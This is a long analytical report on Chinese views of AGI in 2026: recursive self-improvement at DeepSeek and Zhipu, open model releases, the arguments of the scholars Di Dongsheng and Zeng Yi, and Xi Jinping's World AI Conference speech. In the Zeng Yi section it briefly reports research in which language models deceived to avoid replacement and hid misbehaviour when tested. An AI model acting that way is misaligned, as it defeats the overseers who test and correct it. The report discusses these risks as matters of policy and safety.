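Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua professor who has long warned about unsafe AI, gave the closing talk. He said people want AI to take on harder tasks but fear that it will become a new "subject", an independent being with demands of its own. He distinguished three kinds of AI: AI that can act, which already exists; AI that can bear responsibility, which he thought very difficult to build; and conscious AI, which people fear most. He said companies might not need to think as far ahead as conscious AI, but they had to consider alignment and governance.

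Alignment usually means making AI act according to human aims and values. Zhang questioned whether people are a good enough standard, since they can be greedy and deceptive. He thought governing the people who develop and use AI mattered most. At the same event, Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, took a different view of fear. Citing a conversation with his company's chatbot, he said that fear must not stop progress and that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

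### Recursive self-improvement, from theory to fundraising

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Yao told the summit that an early form already existed, saying that Anthropic's Claude had written 95 per cent of the code for the "Claude project". He expected the change to be gradual.

Later in 2026, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argued in ChinaTalk that most Chinese researchers imagined a slower loop than their American counterparts. In their version, AI would learn by acting in the physical world through robots, an approach that suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian also warned that Chinese companies were automating AI research without using the American term for it. MiniMax, for example, said in February that AI generated 80 per cent of its newly committed code.

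Liang does not share the emphasis on robots. In May 2026 he met investors online for four hours, and an apparent record of the meeting leaked in July. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he called world models, which simulate physical surroundings, "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says each DeepSeek model should first help the company build the next one. He considered this the fastest route to AGI, although AI could so far do the work only alongside people.

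Liang has not confirmed the recording, but ChinaTalk says he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. He seems to have spoken more freely than he would have in public. He said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and was buying Huawei chips mainly to support Chinese hardware, which is a self-reliance motive. ChinaTalk notes that he sometimes used phrases like "historic mission" when talking about overcoming the chip restrictions. No one raised the dangers of AGI.

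But he was still trying to raise money. In 2024 he had called the chip embargo DeepSeek's real problem. In 2026 he told investors that the main gap in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model, was in carefully labelled data, and that neither money nor chips set the pace. He expected to close most of that gap within a year. The investors asked more about training on Chinese chips than about anything else, so he had good reason to describe a problem that DeepSeek could solve by itself.

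Liang also told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". The same month, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that a state-backed chip fund was due to join the financing. ChinaTalk doubts that he meant the remark literally and thinks he wanted to assure investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully. The Low Down puts the completed round at 50 billion yuan, 40 per cent of it from Liang. He is risking a large sum on his own research, though as the owner he would also profit if it succeeded.

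Liang said AGI would have no "critical point", even if AI began to speed up its own development. Yao also expected gradual progress. If they are right, a company that is six months behind can still catch up, though it might never do so if self-improvement suddenly accelerated. Both men work for companies that trail the American leaders, and ChinaTalk observes that a company in that position has reason to hope the race is far from over.

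Zhipu made self-improvement a selling point. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Anthropic saw its Mythos model getting closer to recursive self-improvement and that Chinese developers were trying to catch up. TechNode reported that Tang's July letter about a new AGI plan listed "fully self-training" among its four priorities. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* explains that AI systems would create new knowledge by playing against one another. Tang also promised in the letter that safety limits would tighten as the models became more capable.

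Two months later Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60 per cent of it for recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), a Chinese news report. Zhipu told investors that each new model would train in environments built by the previous one. The models would also generate much of their own training data and help improve the software and computer systems they run on.

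A week after the fundraising, on 17 September, Tang announced a first result on X, which China blocks. Zhipu had moved its GLM-5.3-Flash model onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in two weeks. Yicai reported that an agent based on GLM-5.3 did most of the work of improving the system that runs the model for users, and that the system ended up handling 3.2 times as much work as at the start. Tang's team had found that agents often got stuck because they could not identify why a change had made things worse, so it gave the agent quick, specific tests that showed where the system was losing time. In one case the agent traced a delay in moving data and cut the overhead from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

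"We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote in the post. That was a fair description, because the agent made GLM cheaper to run but not more intelligent, and people still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change. The gain was large partly because engineers can usually find many improvements when they first move a model onto unfamiliar chips. Tang said that each task an agent completes can help train its successors. If that works, the loop will start to produce better models as well as cheaper ones.

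Tang had to consider shareholders as well as foreign developers. Three days before his post, Yicai reported that shares in Hong Kong's two leading AI model companies had fallen sharply, and linked the fall to new fundraising and signs of a slowdown at foreign AI giants. The post also helped the case for self-reliance. Running the model on Chinese chips cost close to what it would on mainstream Nvidia chips, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026). Zhipu has a practical reason to care about this because Washington put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

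*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight. The warning is a little more believable because Tang had just raised about 20 billion yuan to pursue the idea. But it also lets Zhipu present itself as responsible to regulators and customers, and Tang did not offer to slow down.

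Tencent changed its emphasis to suit its audience. At a June conference for Tencent's cloud customers, a senior executive and Yao, who by then was in charge of the company's Hunyuan models, talked about making AI useful in practice, according to Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*. In July the Hunyuan team released Hyra-1.0, which 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes as an agent for scientific and engineering tasks, including AI development. In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report that sets out five stages towards AI that improves without human help, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). By the autumn several Chinese companies were announcing their work on self-improving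 AI, though Qian was right to warn that companies might do such work without announcing it.

### Why they release their models

Liang has given different audiences different reasons for open release, though the reasons are compatible. In 2023 he said he wanted even small developers to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology. In 2024 he said that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection against competitors, while a company loses nothing by publishing and earns respect. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". In 2026, when he was seeking investment, he said more about revenue and explained to investors how DeepSeek makes money even though anyone can download its models. Its largest source of income is business customers, and ChinaTalk infers that they pay DeepSeek to run the models for them.

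Lin told the AGI-Next summit that some of Alibaba's open models began almost by accident. His team had built a small model for its own experiments, and a junior colleague wanted to release it so that students with little computing power could finish their degrees. Phone makers then asked for a slightly larger one. Korean developers told him they didn't use Qwen because it understood no Korean, so his team added more languages. Lin also said that much of the team's work serves Alibaba's cloud customers. Open release also helps a company short of chips, because many users run the models on their own machines.

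DeepSeek has kept Liang's 2024 promise not to close its models, and it releases them under a licence that lets anyone use and sell them. In July 2026, Kendra Schaefer told DigiChina that people were speculating about how much longer Chinese companies could afford to release their models openly, partly because frontier models cost so much to train. Xi had just publicly repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, so a company that closed its models might have to explain itself to the government as well as to its users.

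## Two scholars, two arguments: Di Dongsheng on rivalry and Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Chinese officials consult professors on AI more than they consult founders, and two professors have published very different advice. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, wrote in September 2025 about how China can win its competition with the United States. In January 2026, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the *People's Daily* that superintelligence could lead humanity to disaster and that it would be better to slow down a little.

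### Di Dongsheng's plan for winning

Di often talks with officials at the NDRC and the foreign and industry ministries. He published his essay in a monthly report from his own university, so it doesn't commit anyone to its views. The essay came out a month after the AI Plus plan, so he was mostly giving reasons for a policy Beijing had already chosen.

In *China's AI Strategy*, Di likens American AI developers to Daoists seeking immortality. He says the developers expect a large model to reach sudden enlightenment, master every field and then improve itself until no rival can resist it. The Chinese, he says, do not believe in gods and prefer to improve AI one trade at a time, as a craftsman improves his skills. His main example is MegaRobo, a company that earns good profits by automating experiments for drug and chip makers. He was most impressed by its café, where two robot arms can make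 a thousand drinks a day and the human manager only restocks supplies.

Di admits that DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies are also pursuing general AI, but says they all release their models openly, unlike their American rivals. Free models win over foreign developers and poorer countries and stop American companies from building a monopoly. He compares this to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao's civil war strategy of gathering strength in rural areas before taking on the cities. In his comparison, the countryside is the large part of the world outside China and the United States.

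His account of the chip dispute also matches the three stages into which Mao divided a long war. He says American pressure forced China to retreat after 2017, and that China's refusal of Nvidia's weakened chips showed the two sides had reached a stalemate. He expects a Chinese counterattack within five years.

Di sees other advantages for China. American electricity generation has grown slowly for years, and if the United States turned to solar, wind and batteries, it would need Chinese suppliers. He also claims that Chinese people have an innate ethnic talent for mathematics, and that this helped DeepSeek make up for scarce chips. This is a racial stereotype, and his only evidence is photographs of mathematics prize-winners and AI teams. He worries that the best Chinese researchers will leave for higher American salaries.

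Di expects data and revenue to decide the contest in the long run. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and he thinks the side whose AI learns from their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He therefore wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". The products he lists include home robots and medical and military systems.

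Open models fit this plan badly. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines send its developer neither data nor money. American companies may lose them as customers, but China gets their data only if they use services that Chinese companies run. Di also praises Chinese companies for supporting themselves with revenue from customers, but he also asks the state to help them sell at a loss.

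### Checking Di's forecasts

The contrast between the two countries was already too simple when Di published it. That same month, Alibaba's chief executive called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' practical focus to limited resources and state policy, both of which could change much faster than a national disbelief in gods.

Di's chip forecast has until 2030 to come true. "Stalemate" still describes the situation better than "counterattack", because although Zhipu has since moved a model onto more than 100,000 Chinese chips, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered millions of Nvidia cards.

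He also forecasts a crash in American AI shares. Di remembers the internet bubble from graduate school, when he tried to start a company selling clicks to websites. He thought AI investment in 2025 resembled the internet boom of 1999, with Nvidia making money but most well-known AI companies showing little prospect of doing so. He expects the mania to peak and collapse between 2026 and 2030, and advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency. He says the collapse might come when investors realise that AI can keep getting closer to superintelligence without ever reaching it.

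Many people share the financial half of this forecast. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes growing concern about AI valuations and suggests that China could benefit in the long term from a crash. Shen (2026), in *Shen Yan*, drew the more cautious lesson at Peking University that China should avoid a bubble of its own by tying AI investment to the real economy. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, makes a similar criticism in her introduction to Di's essay, where she thinks he worries too little about Xi's own faith that AI can solve China's problems.

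The technical half of Di's argument has held up less well. Di wrote that some companies had found AI less efficient than human programmers, but within five months MiniMax said that AI was writing most of its new code. A crash before 2030 would not show that Di was right about superintelligence, because investors can overpay for a technology that works, as they did with the internet.

His view of society under AI is much darker than his view of China's chances. Cars put coachmen out of work but created more jobs for drivers and mechanics. He argues that AI will create few new jobs because robots will build and repair the robots. He predicts that people will divide into those who control AI and those whom it controls, and that the second group will live short, poor lives inside a comforting illusion. He also expects university degrees to lose their value and most people to contribute to society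 mainly by consuming and giving others emotional support.

Marx expected a society of abundance to distribute goods according to need. Di expects "distribution according to disruption", in which the groups that most alarm the rulers get the most from them. He adds that the distance between the controllers and the controlled will show whether a country is truly socialist or only pretends to be. He does not exempt China from this test, and he leaves open whether free expression or control from above will work better.

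Chinese concern about AI's effect on jobs has grown. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds it among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials, who are also concerned about the public's anxiety. This makes Di's subject timely, but it is not evidence of job losses on the scale he expects. In March 2026, *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* in The New York Times still found high levels of optimism about AI among the Chinese public and policymakers.

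Di connects this forecast to the rivalry with the United States, saying that competition between great powers may increasingly depend on whose institutions adapt faster to the opportunities and disruptions AI brings. But his plan for winning covers chips, talent and foreign markets, and leaves out how China's institutions should adapt and what they should do for the people he expects to be left without useful work.

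### Zeng Yi's case for safety first

Zeng is a scientist with official standing. According to Singer and colleagues, he directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

On 9 January 2026, the *People's Daily* printed his dialogue with Peng Fei, one of its commentators, on page 7. Peng began with an international statement from October 2025 that called for a halt to work on superintelligence. He asked why people were enthusiastic about AGI but afraid of superintelligence.

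Zeng answered that AGI is a tool that processes information, handles many kinds of task and approaches or matches human intelligence. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing, with its own consciousness. People would struggle to understand its thoughts and actions, and even more to control them. He said it might be "super-altruistic" or "super-evil".

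This definition includes consciousness, which his argument doesn't need. A system could outperform people at everything and pursue harmful goals without being conscious. But Chinese researchers may use the word more loosely. When Zhang Bo of Tsinghua warned about "subjective consciousness" in machines, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* took him to mean something like long-term goals, strategic planning and awareness of one's situation. If Zeng means the same, his definition is easier to defend.

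Zeng's own evidence also weakens his distinction between AGI as a tool and superintelligence as a living thing. He cited research in which current language models used deception to avoid being replaced, and hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. If AGI already behaves like this, he said, superintelligence would be more worrying still. But that would mean some of the danger comes from the tools. The distinction is politically convenient, whether or not Zeng meant it to be, because it lets him warn about superintelligence without questioning the AGI research that the Chinese state supports.

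Peng objected that societies had learned to manage every earlier technological revolution. Zeng replied that no earlier tool could think for itself and exceed human intelligence. He argued that a very capable system could cause a catastrophe by acting on goals that differed even slightly from human values. Such a system would also learn from the internet, which records a great deal of bad human behaviour.

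He therefore wants safety to be the "first principle" of development, built into a model like a gene that nobody can remove, and he thinks developers should not weaken safeguards to make a model more capable. He thinks repeated attack, defence and evaluation work well enough against false information and leaks of private data. But he doubts that the usual way of teaching models human values, by training them on people's judgements of their answers, would work on superintelligence. He thinks it would be safer for superintelligence to develop empathy and moral intuition of its own.

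Zeng does not say how anyone could bring this about, or how they would know they had succeeded. A machine that forms its own values may form bad ones, or it could pretend to have good ones, just as the models in his examples hid their misconduct.

Peng then remarked that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor. Zeng warned against an arms race. He said one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation. He called for an efficient international body with the power to act, and said governments must prevent reckless development where rules do not yet exist. He praised the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. He ended by saying he preferred a slightly slower pace to a rush for quick results that could end in irreversible disaster. He did not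 say who should slow down first, by how much, or what would make it safe to speed up again.

### What the party's newspaper printed, and what readers abroad saw

The dialogue appeared in a regular column in which *People's Daily* commentators talk to outsiders. In September 2026 the column also carried a conversation about AI governance with a commentator from a Shanghai newspaper. The column has much less authority than an editorial or an article by the paper's unnamed "commentator". The editors evidently thought it acceptable to tell party members that superintelligence might escape human control and that slowing down could be wise, but the leadership did not necessarily agree. The paper returned to the subject in late July, interviewing Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan about the risks of AI, as Pekingnology reports.

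China Daily published a shortened version of Zeng's argument for foreign readers, *Superintelligence development* (2026), on 12 February, with a note that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". Newspapers routinely add such notes, so this one is not a sign that officials objected to Zeng.

China Daily cut the research on deceptive models and Peng's questions, including his remark about the accelerator. In Chinese, Zeng places a special responsibility on "developed countries" with advanced technology, a group China says it does not belong to. In English, the responsibility falls on "countries with advanced AI technologies", which plainly include China. The editors may only have wanted a less accusing text for foreigners, but the change makes Zeng sound more even-handed in English than he did in the party's own newspaper.

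His statements over several years are better evidence that he means what he says. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In April 2026 he appeared with Xue and two Western researchers at a Capitol Hill event chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, where he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

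He repeated the warning about extinction at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he said that people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and that nobody could ever build a mathematically safe AI. He concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them. This conclusion is too strong, since people rely on many things that are not perfectly safe, including other people.

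Zeng told the forum that losing control of human conduct, starting with AI agents, would be a social disaster. His advice, taken literally, would make the AI Plus plan's targets for the use of agents hard to meet, though Guancha does not report that he mentioned them. In January he hoped that a superintelligence would make its own moral judgements, but he has not yet explained how people could keep control of one that did.

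### Other scientists on the danger

Zeng is one of several senior Chinese scientists who warn about advanced AI. They disagree about what to do.

| Scientist | What worries him | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Machines that can do anything people can, only much faster, by about 2045 | Stronger defences, developed quickly |
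| Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety research that lags behind the abilities of models | Equal progress in both, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" |
| Zhang Bo, professor at Tsinghua University | Systems that people already fail to control fully | Testing and supervision against accidents, and laws against misuse |

Huang has moved between hope and alarm. In 2015 he looked forward to a "superbrain" less narrow-minded than humanity, though he acknowledged it might be a devil rather than an angel. In 2023 he and Zeng signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Huang later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. His academy has produced little safety research.

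Zhou's laboratory has some of China's best tests for dangerous abilities. His law is more a goal than a method, because it gives no way to measure whether safety has kept up. Zhang thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, so nobody can make it obey completely. He sees this as a conflict between intelligence and obedience that better engineering may not remove. If he is right, Zeng's undeletable safety gene would also limit how intelligent a model could become.

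The computer scientist Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, has used stronger language than any of them. He told the World AI Conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Others in China share Di's doubts about superintelligence. Jamestown quotes the chief engineer of the internet regulator saying that large models are overhyped and still far from being real production tools.

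### How an expert's idea reaches policy

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes four layers that shape a Chinese AI rule. An event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi's views and party ideology determine how officials understand it and which solutions they rule out. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks then debate solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, rival ministries turn some of these proposals into rules. Ideas can also travel backwards through these layers.

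The 2022 rules on faked video and audio show how this works. After face-swapping videos caught the public's attention, regulators asked analysts and technical organisations to study possible controls. Tencent promoted the phrase "deep synthesis" to replace the politically toxic "deepfakes", and regulators used it in the title of the rules. Academics and journalists also influenced the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. After they described how algorithms pushed food delivery riders into dangerous schedules, regulators added protections for workers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed such details himself.

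Some experts can speak to leaders directly. Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session on AI. Tan lectured the legislature's standing committee the same year (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Five months later, a body with the same Chinese name debuted in Paris under the English name China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mostly to gain a part in international discussions. The association represents China abroad, and there are few signs that it tests models at home. The scientists got their institution, but it lacks the authority over Chinese developers that their warnings would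 seem to require.

### The limits on disagreement

Chinese experts can argue more freely about some subjects than others. Sheehan says there is almost no room to debate Taiwan, but that debate about AI rules has been unusually lively because the questions are technical and ministries have not yet built up interests to defend. An engineer can call language models overrated without offending anyone important. But experts cannot expect a hearing for proposals that contradict Xi, and party officials generally run the universities that employ most of them.

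Both Di and Zeng stay within these limits. Di considers superintelligence an American obsession, and Zeng mainly criticizes developed countries in his *People's Daily* article. Neither recommends anything that Beijing had ruled out at the time. Zeng's preference for a slower pace is better evidence of his opinions than his closing praise for several of Xi's set phrases, because a slower pace was not an official slogan.

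That preference became harder to voice in the autumn of 2026. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Experts quoted by the *Global Times* said both sides of the American debate were trying to contain China. But published comments may exaggerate the agreement within China. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright.

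It is hard to tell how far Gao's public statements reflect his beliefs and how far they reflect political caution. In 2021 he and Huang co-wrote a paper on AGI warning that a self-improving system would end in catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. On 2 December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. He may hold both views sincerely, since in 2024 he called AGI a distant possibility. But he also sits on the committee that advises the government on AI strategy, and he had little to gain by contradicting the foreign ministry.

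## Xi's speech at the World AI Conference of July 2026: a message to the world

Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, six months after the *People's Daily* printed Zeng's warning about superintelligence. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) notes that Xi had not attended in person since the event began in 2018. The audience included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres.

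Xinhua published the whole speech in Chinese and English. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points out that Xi had previously said most about AI at Politburo study sessions, which outsiders knew only from summaries. But a speech published in full is not necessarily more binding. In Shanghai, Xi spoke for the Chinese government and people. Nine days earlier, he had addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing on behalf of the party's Central Committee, and a Chinese official looking for instructions would read that speech first.

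### The four points

Xi began by recalling that a group of young scholars at Dartmouth, in New Hampshire, had proposed the idea of artificial intelligence seventy years earlier. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi 2026), does not name the United States anywhere else.

Xi's first point was about openness and growth. He called AI a new engine of the world economy and said it was moving from the digital world into the physical one. He asked countries to encourage open source and sharing, and to use AI in every industry. This was close to a foreign version of the AI Plus plan, which he later mentioned by name.

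Xi's second point was about risk. He said AI should be a "trusted tool" and repeated his April 2025 request for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also mentioned "inherent and secondary risks", which he had not mentioned in 2025. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it out of duty, so its place in this speech was notable.

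Xi's third point was that AI should not wear away the world's different cultures, and that humanity's common values should shape AI's values. Johanna Costigan, now DigiChina's editor-at-large, expected Washington to dismiss such statements, but said they were not meant for it. She also doubted that Beijing would apply the principle consistently. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models, and she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

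In his last point, Xi asked for common rules and standards, an important role for the United Nations, and help for the Global South. He warned against creating "new historical injustice" in AI. In 2016 he had told a Chinese audience that missing the industrial revolution left China poor and at the mercy of others. In the 2026 speech, he seemed to invite other countries to see AI in light of that history.

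### The lines aimed at Washington

Two passages were plainly about the United States, although Xi did not name it. At the end of his point on risk, he said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". Chinese ministries use almost the same words to criticize American chip controls. By raising this complaint alongside misuse and human control, Xi in effect listed the chip controls among the dangers of AI.

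Later he said that countries should cooperate on AI like the players in a symphony, and that no one country should turn it into a "solo performance". He then presented the new organisation China had founded for such cooperation. The official English summary, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the complaint about national security but not the musical comparison, so the ministry evidently thought the complaint mattered more.

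Ma reports that Xi spoke shortly after Donald Trump accused China, in a national broadcast, of the "largest compromise of election data in history". Xi's staff must have finished most of the speech before then, so he was probably responding to years of chip controls rather than to the broadcast.

China was open to the same criticism. It was keeping out most of Nvidia's H200 chips at the time, and a year earlier it had raised unproven fears that Nvidia's H20 chips contained back doors.

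### What Xi promised

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join. Twelve of the founders are in Asia and ten in Africa. Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus also signed. Yicai reported that another eight countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, had signed by the end of July.

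According to a statement by the conference chair in the *People's Daily* Overseas Edition, WAICO is meant to help countries of the Global South develop AI faster and catch up, and any country may join. The statement mentions no power to inspect developers or make binding rules. WAICO differs from the international body Zeng had asked for in January, which would be able to act against reckless development.

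Xi also made three promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI courses and seminars;
- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of countries: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS;
- use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI, in 30 countries.

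Anyone can check later whether China kept these promises, which makes them better than a general offer of friendship. They also cost little, since the training amounts to a thousand places a year for the whole developing world. Xi did not announce a budget for any of the promises. He also offered no computing power, although chips are expensive and most of these countries have very few.

### What he told audiences at home

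Xi had discussed technology with two Chinese audiences earlier in the year. On 30 January he addressed a Politburo study session on "future industries", including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. On 8 July he spoke in Beijing at a joint meeting of the national science awards, the two national academies and the national association for science and technology. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) covers the July speech in English.

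Outsiders first knew the January speech through an official summary, available in English as CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). In the summary, Xi praises China's progress and tells officials to "guard against related risks". The full Chinese text, available by June, includes franker remarks that the summary omits. Xi said China had joined the world's leading group but still had quite a few shortcomings. He called for "extraordinary measures", a phrase also used in March's Five-Year Plan, to remove chokepoints quickly. He named the risks as technology getting out of control, ethical failures and misuse of data.

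In a speech on 8 July, Xi said that some fields lacked original research and that scientists and officials were wasting money on duplicated projects. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the speech in full alongside the official summary. Xi wanted financial and industrial policy to help Chinese-developed products find users and improve, much as he had argued in 2016. He also wanted China to use the opportunity created by the global movement of talent to recruit young scientists from abroad.

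| Subject | 30 January: Politburo | 8 July: scientists and officials | 17 July: foreign leaders and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others | Remove chokepoints quickly | Speed up self-reliance; secure China's own supply of research instruments and data | No mention |
| Chips | No mention | Integrated circuits among the priority fields | No mention |
| China's weaknesses | Quite a few shortcomings | Too little original research in some fields; wasted money | No mention |
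| Rivalry | Seize the high ground in technology and industry | Gain more say in international rules | Cooperate; criticism of an unnamed country |
| Control | Technology getting out of control | AI as a "double-edged sword"; safe and controllable technology | Human control; measures against loss of control |
| Open source | No mention | No mention | Encouraged |

Some of these differences come from the subjects of the meetings. The Beijing speech was about all of science, and the January session covered many industries besides AI, so it may mean very little that Xi didn't mention open source at either. His silence about self-reliance in Shanghai is more telling, because he was plainly thinking about the American chip controls.

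Xi had good reason not to repeat his 2016 image of a house built on someone else's foundation. A minister from Ethiopia or Indonesia could apply it to a health service that relies on Chinese AI. Reminding other governments of that argument, or of how badly Chinese companies need foreign chips, would not help him persuade them to adopt Chinese technology.

Xi also raised control of AI in his January speech, which he gave behind closed doors. This suggests that he did not raise it in Shanghai only to reassure foreigners. The editors of the first summary of the January speech replaced the concern with something vaguer, so the evidence comes from the text released later. Officials can revise a speech before they release it, and that text may not match exactly what the Politburo heard. Xi was vaguer about control with the scientists in July, although he gave one of his six points to ethics and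 safety.

### "Loss of control" or "human control"?

Arcesati reported that Xi's Shanghai speech explicitly mentioned loss of control (失控), his first known reference to it about AI in particular. On this point, the foreign ministry's English summary includes only the milder statement that AI must be "always under human control".

The full Chinese and English texts, which the foreign affairs office of Yunnan province published together, show that Xi used both expressions. In his second point, he asked countries to keep AI 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". In his closing remarks, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to 防范失控 ("forestall loss of control" in the official English). Arcesati is right, and the apparent conflict comes from the summary. Its editors also cut most of the closing remarks from the Chinese version, so they were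 probably saving space rather than hiding the phrase from foreigners.

Xi's 2023 initiative had already used the phrase about human control. "Loss of control" (失控) is more direct because it names the failure, but Xi did not say what might get out of control. Chinese speakers also use the term for a skidding car or runaway prices. He could have meant an AI system that escapes its operators, or an industry that grows faster than the government can regulate it.

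His wording elsewhere slightly favours the first meaning. He listed misuse separately from human control, so control must cover more than preventing misuse. The conference chair's statement also helps to explain "inherent and secondary risks", because it applies the same terms to AI agents. It says developers should make the agents themselves safer and deal with the risks that come from using them, so an inherent risk is one that lies in the system.

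This falls short of a fear of superintelligence. Samm Sacks of the New America think tank told DigiChina that the smaller sessions she attended were about governing agents, with discussions of whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. Xi's phrase could apply to an agent that wrecks a company's records as well as to a machine that threatens humanity. Arcesati herself was not sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers do. She mentioned an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, that treats human control more broadly as keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI.

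People who went to the conference disagreed about how much had changed, as *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) shows. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". But people close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Institute, that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. Both accounts can be true, since regulators may need time to turn Xi's new language into rules.

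Lu thinks the success of Chinese models explains the new tone. While those models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as somebody else's problem. Now that China wants to lead, it has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. She leaves open whether this is strategy or opportunism. Her explanation fits the Shanghai speech better than the January one, which Xi gave to a domestic audience.

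The Chinese and English texts differ more over one of the party's set phrases. In Chinese, Xi said that China always gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Foreign listeners heard a commitment to safety, but not that development matters just as much.

### Why China is courting poorer countries

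Chinese officials present the offer as a public good. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls WAICO a concrete step towards AI that benefits everyone. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued in *Beijing Review* that AI should be a shared resource for development rather than a means for a few countries to compete and build monopolies. Guterres told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say.

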